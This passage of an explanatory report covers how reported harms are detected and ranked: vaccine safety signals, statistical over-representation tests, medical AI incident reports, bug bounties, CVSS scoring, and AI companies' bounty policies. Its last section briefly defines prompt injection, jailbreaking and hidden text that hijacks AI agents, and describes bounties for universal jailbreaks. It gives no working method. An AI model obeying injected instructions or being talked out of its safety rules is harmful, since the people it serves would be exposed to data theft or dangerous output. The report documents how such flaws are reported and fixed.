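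The agency found the excess only when it separated the unusual clots from the rest and younger people from older people. The 25 unusual cases made up about 5% of the reports, and ordinary clots are common enough to hide an increase of that size in a count of all clots. The same approach also revealed the risk of myocarditis in young men after other COVID-19 vaccines.

No trial of realistic size would have found the rare condition reported after AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Twenty-five cases in 20 million people is 1 in 800,000, so a trial would have needed about 2.4 million participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The true rate was probably higher. The Danish Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* page describes two reports of the condition among just over 140,000 vaccinated Danes, about eleven times the overall rate. This could be a coincidence, or Danish doctors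 might have been quicker to recognise and report the condition.

The agency also had advantages that are rare in drug safety. It knew roughly how many people had received the vaccine, millions had received it within weeks, and doctors and journalists were watching closely. But this attention contributed to countries suspending the vaccine while people were dying of COVID-19, even though the agency considered it beneficial. The European Medicines Agency's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* later confirmed that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks in adults of every age group.

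### What the ratio can miss

Under-reporting weakens all of these methods. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Later estimates of reporting rates for vaccines are higher but vary widely. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, estimated that the US system received reports of between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine.

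Under-reporting distorts the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) less than it distorts a simple count, because reluctance to report cancels out if it affects all drugs and events equally, as does the number of people taking the drug. But under-reporting still delays the first few reports. At a reporting rate of 6%, it takes an average of about 50 cases to produce the three reports that the usual cut-off requires. If a drug has harmed ten people, there is a better than even chance that none of those cases has been reported, and a list of designated events can't help until one is.

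Publicity causes a different problem, known as stimulated reporting. Suppose a news story about Drug X and nausea brings in 1,800 more reports of nausea. The drug now has 2,000 reports, the four cases of liver failure make up 0.2% of them instead of 2%, and the PRR falls from 20 to 2. Chi-squared falls below 4, so the signal disappears even though the four cases remain. Reports of a common side effect can therefore hide a rare one, even in a system designed to prevent this. If the story is about liver failure instead, the ratio may rise because doctors report cases they would otherwise have ignored. The European guideline suggests also monitoring how disproportionality changes over time, which is less sensitive to general publicity about a product.

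Reports about other drugs can also hide a signal, an effect called masking. If one heavily reported drug added 1,900 cases of liver failure to the 100 in the comparison group, liver failure would make up almost 2% of the reports about other drugs, and Drug X's PRR would drop to about 1. European regulators received so many reports about COVID-19 vaccines that they studied whether these were masking signals for other medicines.

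One remedy is to calculate the ratio separately for different ages or regions. The European guideline reports that in large international databases, though perhaps not in small ones, this improved both the detection of real side effects and the share of flagged pairs that were real. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes a similar approach, in which the Uppsala centre used vigiRank to score reports separately within four age groups of children. Because children generate fewer reports than adults, the guideline also recommends a lower minimum count for them. Splitting the data can hide some side effects, however. If most patients in a subgroup take the same class of drug, a side effect of the whole class will look normal there.

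Most flagged pairs are not new side effects. Evans and colleagues applied their cut-offs to 15 new drugs with many reports and obtained 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' illness, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. In 2025 the EMA's staff examined 1,201 potential signals, closed 74%, and sent 33, or 2.7%, to the agency's safety committee. Most of the rest were still open or under observation at the end of the year.

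Reports from drug companies had an even lower yield. Between 2018 and 2025, companies in a pilot scheme searched EudraVigilance and sent regulators 61 separate notifications of possible signals. Regulators considered 13 of them valid, and only one reached the safety committee.

A low yield can still be worth the effort. The committee assessed 60 signals in 2025, including some from national regulators, and 26 led to new information for patients and doctors. One of these was about eyelash growth in patients taking afatinib, a cancer drug. Another signal, about elderly people needing hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal EU review. Any method that selects for novelty will produce both minor and serious signals, so somebody has to decide which to examine first.

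### Reports about medical AI

Medical devices that use AI are covered by a reporting system designed for other products. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals report device problems to an FDA database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined MAUDE reports on about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023 and concluded that the system was insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. One reason was that it has no good way to record failures particular to AI, such as a loss of accuracy when patients differ from those in the training data.

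Reports often lack the detail needed to judge whether AI contributed to a problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 of them, and 148 contained too little information to decide. A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) calculated from such data would compare devices on events that nobody had properly identified.

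This is partly an old problem in medicine. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. AI makes the problem harder because its errors may look like ordinary bad luck. A patient who collapses after an injection at least knows about the injection, but if an image-reading tool misses a tumour, the patient may be diagnosed a year later by a doctor who doesn't know that software read the first scan.

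Hospitals may be better able than a national database to catch such errors when staff can see the AI's output. Dai and colleagues describe a system in which clinicians comment on the notes an AI scribe writes during appointments, and the hospital keeps both the scribe's text and the corrections. Repeated corrections can reveal a specific fault, such as mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital can then warn its clinicians and the developer. The method depends on a clinician noticing the mistake, so a plausible wrong dose that nobody corrects would not appear in the corrections.

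## Vaccine myocarditis in young men: harm concentrated in a small group

European regulators found the rare clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine partly by looking at younger people separately. In 2021, American regulators also had to detect a harm concentrated in a small group. The mRNA vaccines made by Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna sometimes caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men after the second dose. Reports arrived from the first weeks of the vaccination campaign, but for months the rate across all ages looked low.

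### How officials noticed the problem

Israel began vaccinating teenagers aged 16 and over in late January 2021, so it had many young recipients early. On 28 February, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) circulated a message that Israel was noticing many reports of myocarditis, "particularly in young people" (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2025).

Israel asked how many cases the Americans had seen and how many doses they had given to people aged 16 to 30. A draft reply, *Summary of VAERS Reports of myocarditis, pericarditis and myopericarditis*, reported 27 cases of inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining, found in a 23 February search of VAERS, the US database of vaccine reports. The draft gave a rate of 0.7 per million doses across all ages and left the number of doses given to young people for the CDC to fill in.

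Two months later the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said the agency had deliberately looked for a signal in more than 200 million doses and had not seen one. *U.S. CDC has not seen link between heart inflammation and COVID-19 vaccines* (Erman, 2021) reported her remarks for Reuters and noted that the US campaign had started with older people, while the concern was about the young. The Department of Defense was already investigating 14 cases among people vaccinated through the military's health services.

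CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* of 17 May 2021 describes myocarditis cases in adolescents and young adults, more often in males than females, more often after the second dose, and usually within four days of vaccination. It also states that rates "have not differed from expected baseline rates". The group's next report, a week later, found more cases than expected in VAERS among people aged 16 to 24 after a second dose, but still no difference in a separate system based on health records.

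Israel's health ministry announced a possible link on 2 June. In a statement quoted in Full Fact's *Possible link between Pfizer second dose and mild heart inflammation*, it said the link was strongest at ages 16 to 19 and weakened with age. The American vaccine committee reviewed the evidence on 23 June, almost four months after Israel's first question.

### Why the total looked normal

*Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives the rates that the committee saw. Up to 11 June, VAERS had received 40.6 myocarditis reports per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, and 2.4 among older males. The rates for females in the same age groups were 4.2 and 1.0.

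The overall rate depends on who has had the vaccine, even if the risk to each group stays the same. At the June rates, if males under 30 had received only 2% of the second doses given to males, the rate for all males would have been about 3.2 per million, which is hard to distinguish from the 2.4 for males 30 and over when there are only a few dozen reports. If males under 30 had received half the doses, the rate would have been 21.5, and the vaccine would have looked worrying rather than almost harmless.

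The CDC counts in Science News' *The benefits of COVID-19 mRNA vaccines outweigh the risk* show how uneven the harm was. Among men aged 18 to 24, 1 to 8 cases would normally be expected, and the CDC observed 219. Among men 65 and over, it expected 3 to 35 and observed 11. Including the older men in the total adds many doses but no excess cases. By June the excess among the young was large enough to show in the total for males, with 530 cases against at most 117 expected, but millions of young men had already received their second dose.

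Under-reporting may also have delayed the signal. In May, CDC staff discussing a possible alert wrote that "providers aren't reporting these cases to VAERS", according to records quoted in a 2025 report by the Office of Senator Ron Johnson, a fierce critic of the agency.

### Comparing shares of reports with shares of people

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a way to find such a group while reports are still coming in. They divide each group's share of the reports by its share of the people exposed to get the group's over-representation. In the June figures, males aged 12 to 29 had received about a sixth of the second doses given to males and accounted for about three-quarters of the male cases, an over-representation of 4.7.

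Drug regulators use disproportionality, which compares one product with others. Over-representation compares groups of people who used the same product, so it requires no data on other products. It requires the make-up of the exposed population but not its total size.

A group can be over-represented because its members suffer more harm or because they report more. Dai and colleagues separate the two with a short derivation. Let *G* stand for belonging to the group, *R* for sending a report and *Y* for suffering the harm. By Bayes' rule, a group's over-representation equals its reports per person divided by everyone's reports per person:

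Pr[*G* | *R*] ÷ Pr[*G*] = Pr[*R* | *G*] ÷ Pr[*R*]

Reports per person are harms per person multiplied by reports per harm. The right-hand side is therefore the product of two ratios:

Over-representation = relative risk × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

Relative risk is how often the group suffers the harm compared with the whole population. If over-representation is at least β, and the group's reports per harm are at most *b* times the average, then:

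Relative risk ≥ β ÷ *b*

Suppose 100,000 people use a product, 4,000 of them suffer harm, and the company receives 400 reports, or one for every ten harms. A group of 10,000 users sends 70 of the reports. The group has 10% of the users but sends 17.5% of the reports, so β is 1.75. If its members send at most 25% more reports per harm than average, *b* is 1.25 and the 70 reports represent at least 560 harms. That is at least 5.6% of the group, compared with 4% of all users, so the relative risk is at least 1.4.

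"Reports per harm" is broader than the reporting rate because it also counts reports from people who suffered no harm. A group that sends many mistaken reports has a high ratio even if its injured members report no more often than injured people in other groups.

### When to raise the alarm

With few reports, a group can be over-represented by chance. Checking after every report makes a false alarm more likely, and checking dozens of groups makes it more likely still. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, α, however often the analyst looks. To allow for many groups, they divide α by the number of groups.

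Their simplest test counts the reports from each group and flags the group when the count exceeds what β would allow by a safety margin. The test has an exact version, whose guarantee holds for any number of reports, and an approximate version, which has a smaller margin and stops sooner. The approximate version's guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports, so Dai and colleagues required at least 25 before it could stop.

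Another test works like a series of bets. Take a group that makes up 5% of the people exposed, with β set at 2, so the test looks for a share of reports above 10%. The analyst starts with a stake of 1, and the test adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive. At the largest bet allowed, every report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.9 and every other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group's true share is 10%, the stake doesn't grow on average, so a large increase is evidence that the share is higher. With 29 groups and α at 0.1, the test flags a group when its stake reaches 290. For a group whose true share of reports is no more than twice its share of the people exposed, the chance of ever being flagged is at most 1 in 290. The chance of wrongly flagging any of the 29 groups is therefore at most 10%.

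### The test on the vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues ran the tests on the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order they arrived. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, and set α to 0.1. They first set β to 2, assuming that unharmed people in any group report at no more than twice the population's average rate. Under that assumption, false reports alone cannot push a group's over-representation above 2, so a group above 2 must include some people who were harmed.

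| Test | Men 18–29, β = 2 | Men 18–29, β = 3 | Boys 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate count | 34 reports (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |
| Exact count | 69 reports (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |

All three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. They flagged boys later, largely because 12-to-15-year-olds could not get the vaccine until May. One test flagged the men on 22 February, one day before the search that led to the all-ages rate of 0.7 per million, but that test has the weakest guarantee of the three. The betting test's date of 23 March is more reliable and still two months before the CDC's advisers recorded an excess in VAERS.

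The order of the reports seems to have helped. When Dai and colleagues shuffled them 100 times, the approximate test flagged some group within 100 reports in every shuffle, the betting test in about 80, and the exact test in about 20.

The test also had an advantage because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. They suggest that early case studies could have prompted the choice, though the CDC might not have needed prompting, since it was monitoring myocarditis along with more than 20 other conditions. Running the test on 20 conditions instead of one would raise the betting threshold from 290 to 5,800. Because the stake grows by multiplication, reaching that level would take only about 50% more reports. A condition that nobody had thought to list would still go untested.

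Over-representation does not show that the vaccine was the cause, either. Myocarditis is more common in young males, vaccinated or not, so they would probably be over-represented in the reports even if the vaccine were harmless. The conclusive evidence that it was the cause comes from comparing the number of cases with the number expected. The CDC expected at most about two cases per million doses in any male age group, but there were about 50 per million at ages 18 to 24.

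An alarm in March would probably not have changed the committee's recommendation, but doctors and young men would have known two or three months sooner that chest pain after a second dose needed attention. Gargano and colleagues estimated that a million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29 would prevent 560 hospital admissions for COVID-19 and six deaths over 120 days, and would be followed by 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis. CDC doctors had confirmed 323 cases in people under 30, of whom 96% had gone to hospital and none had died by the time of the report. The committee kept recommending the vaccine for everyone aged 12 and over.

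### The test on mortgage refusals

In their other experiment, Dai and colleagues used American mortgage applications from 2019, in which journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. The data covered about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Nobody had reported a refusal, so the researchers simulated three versions of the reports. In the first, most reports came from refused applicants with healthy finances. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, most reports came from those with the weakest finances, whose refusals did not count as harm.

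The table gives results for the betting test, averaged over 100 random orderings. The guaranteed risk is β divided by the largest *b* of any group.

| Who reports | Largest *b* | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Guaranteed relative risk, β = 1.8 | Actual relative risk of first group flagged, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 | 16,425 | 1.3 | 1.98 |
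| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 9,977 | 0.8 | 1.89 |
| Mostly weak finances | 2.7 | 403 | 4,629 | 0.7 | 1.76 |

In the last two rows, the bound does not guarantee that the flagged group was harmed more than average, since a relative risk of 0.7 or 0.8 would mean less harm than average. The test still found groups that lenders had treated much worse than average. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the flagged group also over-reports the most, but this was usually not true.

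The approximate test gave misleading results in one case, when β was 1.6 and most reports came from people with weak finances. The groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. It was also by far the fastest test, so an organisation that wants early warnings has to accept more misleading ones. Dai and colleagues prefer the betting test, and suggest starting with a low β and raising it as reports accumulate.

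Disparities in lending also take far more reports to establish than the vaccine's harm did, because they are smaller. Myocarditis was several times as common in young men as in the rest of the population. Establishing a β of 1.8 in lending took thousands of reports, which a small organisation might never receive.

### Small groups and missing fields

If two groups are equally over-represented, the tests flag the larger one first. Suppose one group makes up 10% of users and another 1%, and each group's share of reports is three times its share of users. With β at 2 and 29 groups, the betting test would need roughly 200 reports to flag the larger group and about 2,600 to flag the smaller, even with every bet at the best size. The test removes much of the disadvantage of being a small group, since its result doesn't depend on how many reports other problems have attracted, but a very small group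 may still wait a long time to be flagged.

Finding harm concentrated in a small group also requires data that identify the group. VAERS reports do not record race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues could not test for differences between racial groups, and in July 2021 the CDC was still collecting this information on the myocarditis cases. The published vaccination figures gave age and sex separately, so the researchers had to estimate the share of vaccinated people who were young men by multiplying the share who were young by the share who were men. This assumes that men and women of each age were equally likely to get the vaccine.

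### How much reporting differs between groups

The bound is only as good as the guess at *b*, which cannot be determined from reports alone. The New York tree study by Liu and colleagues gives an idea of how large *b* can be. They used the pace of duplicate reports to estimate the average wait for a first report. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, it was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens.

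These borough-wide averages understate the threefold gap between individual neighbourhoods. If a small group reports three times as readily as everyone else, *b* is close to 3, and an over-representation of 1.75 does not establish that the group is at higher risk. A reporting difference that large could not fully explain the finding on young men, because dividing their over-representation of 4.7 by 3 still leaves a relative risk of almost 1.6.

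The opposite error is worse for triage. If a small group suffers three times the average harm but is a third as likely to report it, the group will send about as many reports as its size would predict, and the test will never flag it. In Queens, the highest-risk trees were typically dealt with 14 days after the problem began, compared with 2 days in Manhattan. A substantial part of the difference was time spent waiting for someone to report the problem.

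The city's parks department was considering several remedies, including proactive inspections in areas that report less and ranking incidents by when they probably began instead of when someone first reported them. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to more than 900,000 reports in Chicago. Areas with more Black residents reported more slowly in both cities, but some other patterns differed, so one city's estimates can't simply be used for another.

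Myocarditis and refused loans are private, so strangers do not send the duplicate reports that the method needs. For such harms, an organisation might ask a random sample of people who did not report whether they had been harmed. This costs more than counting reports, but it measures *b* directly.

### Trials on AI systems

In June 2026, Dai and colleagues wrote in a paper that public systems for aggregated individual reporting were not in mainstream use for AI. They describe one precedent from 2020 and 2021, when Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations most seriously affected people who did not speak English.

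The closest trial on a newer AI product, *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), analysed a large US hospital system's feedback on an AI medical scribe, covering 50,123 appointments and 470 doctors. Only 55 doctors sent written comments, and one of them sent 151 of the 467. The researchers grouped the comments about safety by topic. The largest topic was mistakes about medicines, with 72 comments, followed by sleep medicine with 67.

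The sleep medicine comments seem to have come mostly from one specialist. They show that the scribe made mistakes in that clinic, but not that it does worse in sleep medicine than elsewhere. An over-representation test could easily flag sleep medicine anyway, because it assumes that reports are independent, and dozens of comments from one person are not. Counting each doctor once would be safer, but with 55 doctors spread over many specialties, it would leave little data to test. The researchers tried a simple correction for such outliers, but it didn't work. They also warn that doctors who don't comment aren't necessarily satisfied, since they can correct a note without telling anyone.

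In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested continuous monitoring on 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Their method looks for topics that take up a growing share of the posts and does not compare groups of users. Such a comparison would be very difficult because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and ChatGPT's user demographics are not public. To run the over-representation test on a chatbot, a developer would need to know who was complaining and who was using it. Speakers of the unrecognised dialect, for instance, would stand out quickly among complaints about speech recognition, but only if the company had recorded which dialect each user spoke.

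## Software vulnerabilities and bug bounties

The over-representation test needed dozens of reports to flag young men, and the usual cut-off for drug side effects is three. In computer security, one report can be enough. Software companies that run bug bounties pay outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in one year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*.

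### Paying for the first report

A researcher who finds a flaw sends the company a private report explaining how to reproduce it. If reviewers confirm that the flaw is real, new and covered by the programme's rules, they rate its severity, which largely determines the reward.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's AI assistant, pays $10,000 to $30,000 for a report of a critical flaw that lets an attacker inject code. It pays $10,000 to $20,000 if the flaw is important, $1,000 to $5,000 if it is moderate, and nothing if it is low-severity. The amount within each range depends on the quality of the report. The lowest award for a critical flaw is twice the highest award for a moderate one. The number of people who complained about a flaw does not affect the award.

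Duplicate reports of a vulnerability usually earn nothing. Rao explains in *Does it matter who submitted the finding first?* that on the bounty platform Cantina, only the first valid report of an issue can be paid. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*, a guide to doubtful cases, recommends paying for an eligible finding that leads the company to change its code. If a bounty program paid everyone who reported a flaw, a researcher would have an incentive to submit the same flaw under several names. Public votes can be distorted in a similar way, which is why one Mozilla developer didn't trust them.

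The formula for expected reports doesn't apply to bug bounties, because researchers search for flaws instead of waiting to be harmed by them. A flaw that nobody has exploited has no victims and would attract no votes, but it can still earn the highest reward. The number of people exposed also matters much less, as long as someone thinks the product is worth searching.

Intigriti's *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions* argues that duplicate reports can show a flaw is easy to find, which may be a reason to fix it sooner. If ten researchers found it in a month, an attacker probably could as well. Report volume is therefore a clue to how likely an attack is, but not to how much damage it would do. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, leaves report volume out of the summary of its triage rules in *HackerOne Process*. Reviewers put the most severe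 reports first, close duplicates and start with the oldest.

### Scoring one flaw with CVSS

GitLab's reviewers rate severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used scale. According to the specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, published by FIRST, the non-profit that owns the scale, version 4 has three groups of metrics that affect the score. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, Threat metrics describe what attackers are doing with it, and Environmental metrics describe a particular user's systems. If a scorer leaves out the Threat and Environmental metrics, the calculation assumes the worst case for both.

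A flaw in curl shows how CVSS scoring works. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. In October 2026 its developers fixed what project leader Daniel Stenberg described as one of its worst vulnerabilities in a long time. When curl uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could make it use memory it had already released, and might then run its own code on the user's machine. curl's developers do not publish CVSS scores, but Stenberg's account is detailed enough to calculate one.

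| Base metric | Question for the scorer | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where can the attack come from? | Network | Any server on the internet could attempt it |
| Attack complexity | Must the attacker defeat built-in defences? | High | Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory |
| Attack requirements | Must other conditions hold? | Present | The upload must be about 135 KB and the memory laid out in a particular way |
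| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account? | None | The victim's machine connects to the attacker |
| User interaction | Must another person do something? | None or Passive | A person may start the upload, or a program may do so automatically |
| Impact on the vulnerable system | How much confidentiality, integrity and availability is lost? | High for all three | The attacker could run any code that fits |
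| Impact on other systems | The same question for systems beyond it | None for all three | The flaw alone does not reach them |

Version 4 turns these ratings into a number with a lookup table. Its designers sorted the possible combinations into 270 groups and used experts' comparisons of their severity to set the scores. The curl flaw scores 9.2 (critical) if the scorer chooses "None" for user interaction and 7.7 (high) if the scorer chooses "Passive". These scores fall to 8.2 (high) and 6.8 (medium) when the scorer adds the Threat information that a demonstration of the attack is public but nobody has reported a real one. curl's own team rated the flaw high. They thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult outside a laboratory and that an attempt would most likely cause a crash.

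### Adding the chance of an attack

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the Base score measures severity, not risk, and should not be used alone, but many organisations use it that way. According to Synack's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*, more than half of the 25,000-plus vulnerabilities disclosed in 2022 had a high or critical Base score. That is more than 34 a day, so a security team that followed the Base score would still need another way to choose among them.

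Expected harm depends on the chance of harm as well as its severity, and security teams have several ways to account for that chance. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability. Suppose one flaw has a CVSS severity score of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of exploitation, and another has a score of 7.5 and a 20% chance. Attackers are 200 times as likely to exploit the second flaw, so fixing it first prevents more expected harm unless an attack through the other would do more than 200 times the damage.

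A simpler tool is the catalogue that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In 2021, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. One confirmed attack can be enough to put a flaw on the list, much as one report of liver failure is enough for European drug regulators.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, an organisation considers whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much the organisation's mission and the public's well-being depend on the system. The answers lead to one of four actions, ranging from routine monitoring to fixing the flaw as soon as possible. The same flaw might therefore need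 immediate work at a hospital but none this month at a company that uses the software only for testing.

Ranking flaws by their likelihood of being attacked can bring back the bias towards common failures. EPSS is trained on past attacks, so it is likely to be least reliable for a flaw unlike any that attackers have used before. CISA can list a flaw only after attackers have used it and somebody has noticed. In September 2008 the Windows flaw behind MS08-067 would have had neither an EPSS estimate nor a place on the list, because only the attackers knew about it. Attacks on a few selected people, such as dissidents, may also leave too few traces for either method to detect. Evidence of exploitation is a strong reason to fix a flaw quickly, but not having it does little to justify delay when the flaw could do enormous damage.

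Microsoft uses a different method to rank attacks that its security software has already detected. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, cite earlier work in which large organisations faced up to 232 security incidents a day and never resolved about half of them. Their system breaks each incident down into signals, such as the attacker's technique or the involvement of an important account. It gives more weight to rare signals and limits the effect of repetition. The weight of a signal is

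rarity = log((*N* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1))

where *N* is the number of incidents in the past 30 days and *n* is the number that contained the signal. With natural logarithms, a signal found in one incident in ten has a rarity of 2.3, and one found in one incident in 10,000 has a rarity of 9.2. The system multiplies this by a count that levels off. At a typical setting, one occurrence in an incident of average length counts as 1, and no amount of repetition can count as more than 2.2. Even a hundred repetitions of the common signal add at most about 5 points, whereas a single occurrence of the rare one adds 9.2.

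Freitas and colleagues warn that rare signals are not always urgent, because some customers write detection rules that attach rare labels to trivial alerts. Microsoft's researchers therefore adjust the weights by hand, mostly downwards. The system also ignores any new signal until the next daily update, which filters out meaningless novelties but also gives no weight to a completely new kind of evidence on its first day. In tests across 1,000 organisations, experts agreed with 92.8% of the incidents the system ranked in the top ten. Analysts also interacted with alert details 5.8% more than when incidents were sorted by severity, although this shows only what caught their attention, not whether they stopped more attacks.

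### Ranks, arithmetic and disagreement

Severity ratings such as "low" and "high" are ranks. They don't establish how much worse one level is than another, so arithmetic on them can mislead. As Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, version 3.1 of CVSS gave each rating a numerical value and calculated the score from those values. Version 4 improves on this by relying on experts' comparisons, but a score of 9 still doesn't mean twice the damage of a 4.5.

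A team that multiplies a flaw's severity score by its probability of exploitation can still rank rare, severe flaws too low. A flaw with a score of 9 and a 1% chance of exploitation gets 0.09, and a flaw with a score of 4.5 and a 3% chance gets 0.135. Ranking the second flaw higher is right only if the first would do less than three times as much damage, but a flaw that gives an attacker complete control might do hundreds of times as much. Teams can avoid this error by estimating the number of people affected or the money lost, even if the estimate is only accurate to within a factor of ten. A decision tree also avoids multiplying the score, but its designers still have to decide how to weigh severity against likelihood, and users may not notice that choice.

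People also disagree about the ratings themselves. curl's developers call CVSS "a broken system" in their disclosure policy and say that choosing between four levels, from low to critical, is hard enough. The table above supports their view, since one debatable answer moved the flaw from high to critical.

curl's own records show how far severity ratings can differ. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an automated service that searches open-source software for flaws, sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities, rating one medium and the rest low. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team agreed with the scanner's rating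 in only four cases. Part of the gap arose because curl had raised its minimum standard for a low-severity vulnerability.

Almost all of this disagreement was about whether minor problems counted as vulnerabilities, which matters little for deciding what to examine first. The same level of disagreement about the worst flaws would be alarming, but the curl team confirmed the serious upload flaw within hours of receiving the report in September. However, curl's reviewers know their code unusually well, and a hospital or small company using the same software would have much less information to judge by.

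### What AI companies pay for

AI developers have adopted bug bounties, but mostly for flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI problem.

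| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting a copy of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the AI reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking the AI out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 1 | 6 |

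Companies gave several reasons for the exclusions. Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and Amazon saw no clear security impact in hallucinations. Meta excluded problems that its staff could not consistently reproduce. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents, most of which concerned harmful content. The policies therefore least encourage reports of the kind of failure that has most often appeared in the news.

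Microsoft grades AI security flaws by their consequences. A prompt injection that steals another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if the victim has to click. Harmful content gets no severity rating. Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, and its Copilot bounty typically pays nothing for such reports. Its content categories include hate speech, self-harm and fairness, which covers worse service for a demographic group. The hypothetical AI assistant's failure to recognise a dialect would probably count as a fairness problem, and its dangerous dose advice might come under self-harm, which includes encouraging behaviour that could cause injury. Microsoft could investigate both, but its published scale wouldn't help reviewers decide which was worse.

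Google introduced a separate AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, although Google encourages people to report them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google says it cares deeply about these problems but does not consider a bounty the right way to handle them.

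OpenAI runs a separate *Safety Bug Bounty* for safety problems that are not security flaws. It excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find online. OpenAI may reward reports outside the listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the company can take specific steps to fix it. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems. For attacks in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent, the behaviour must occur at least half of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*.

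Reviewers need a rule like this to confirm that a reported failure is real, but it works against rare failures. An attack that succeeds one time in ten would not qualify, yet it could hijack about 100,000 agents if someone tried it on a million. The dangerous dose advice, which harms one user in 100,000, would probably fail any consistency test.

The largest safety reward is for reports related to a severe harm that may never have occurred. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer all of the company's test questions on biological dangers. That is more than six times the top reward in its general safety programme. Anthropic invites reports on any safety concern about its Claude models, but its bounty has also focused on universal jailbreaks. These programmes show that companies will pay for a single report of a rare failure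 if they have decided in advance that the harm would be severe enough.

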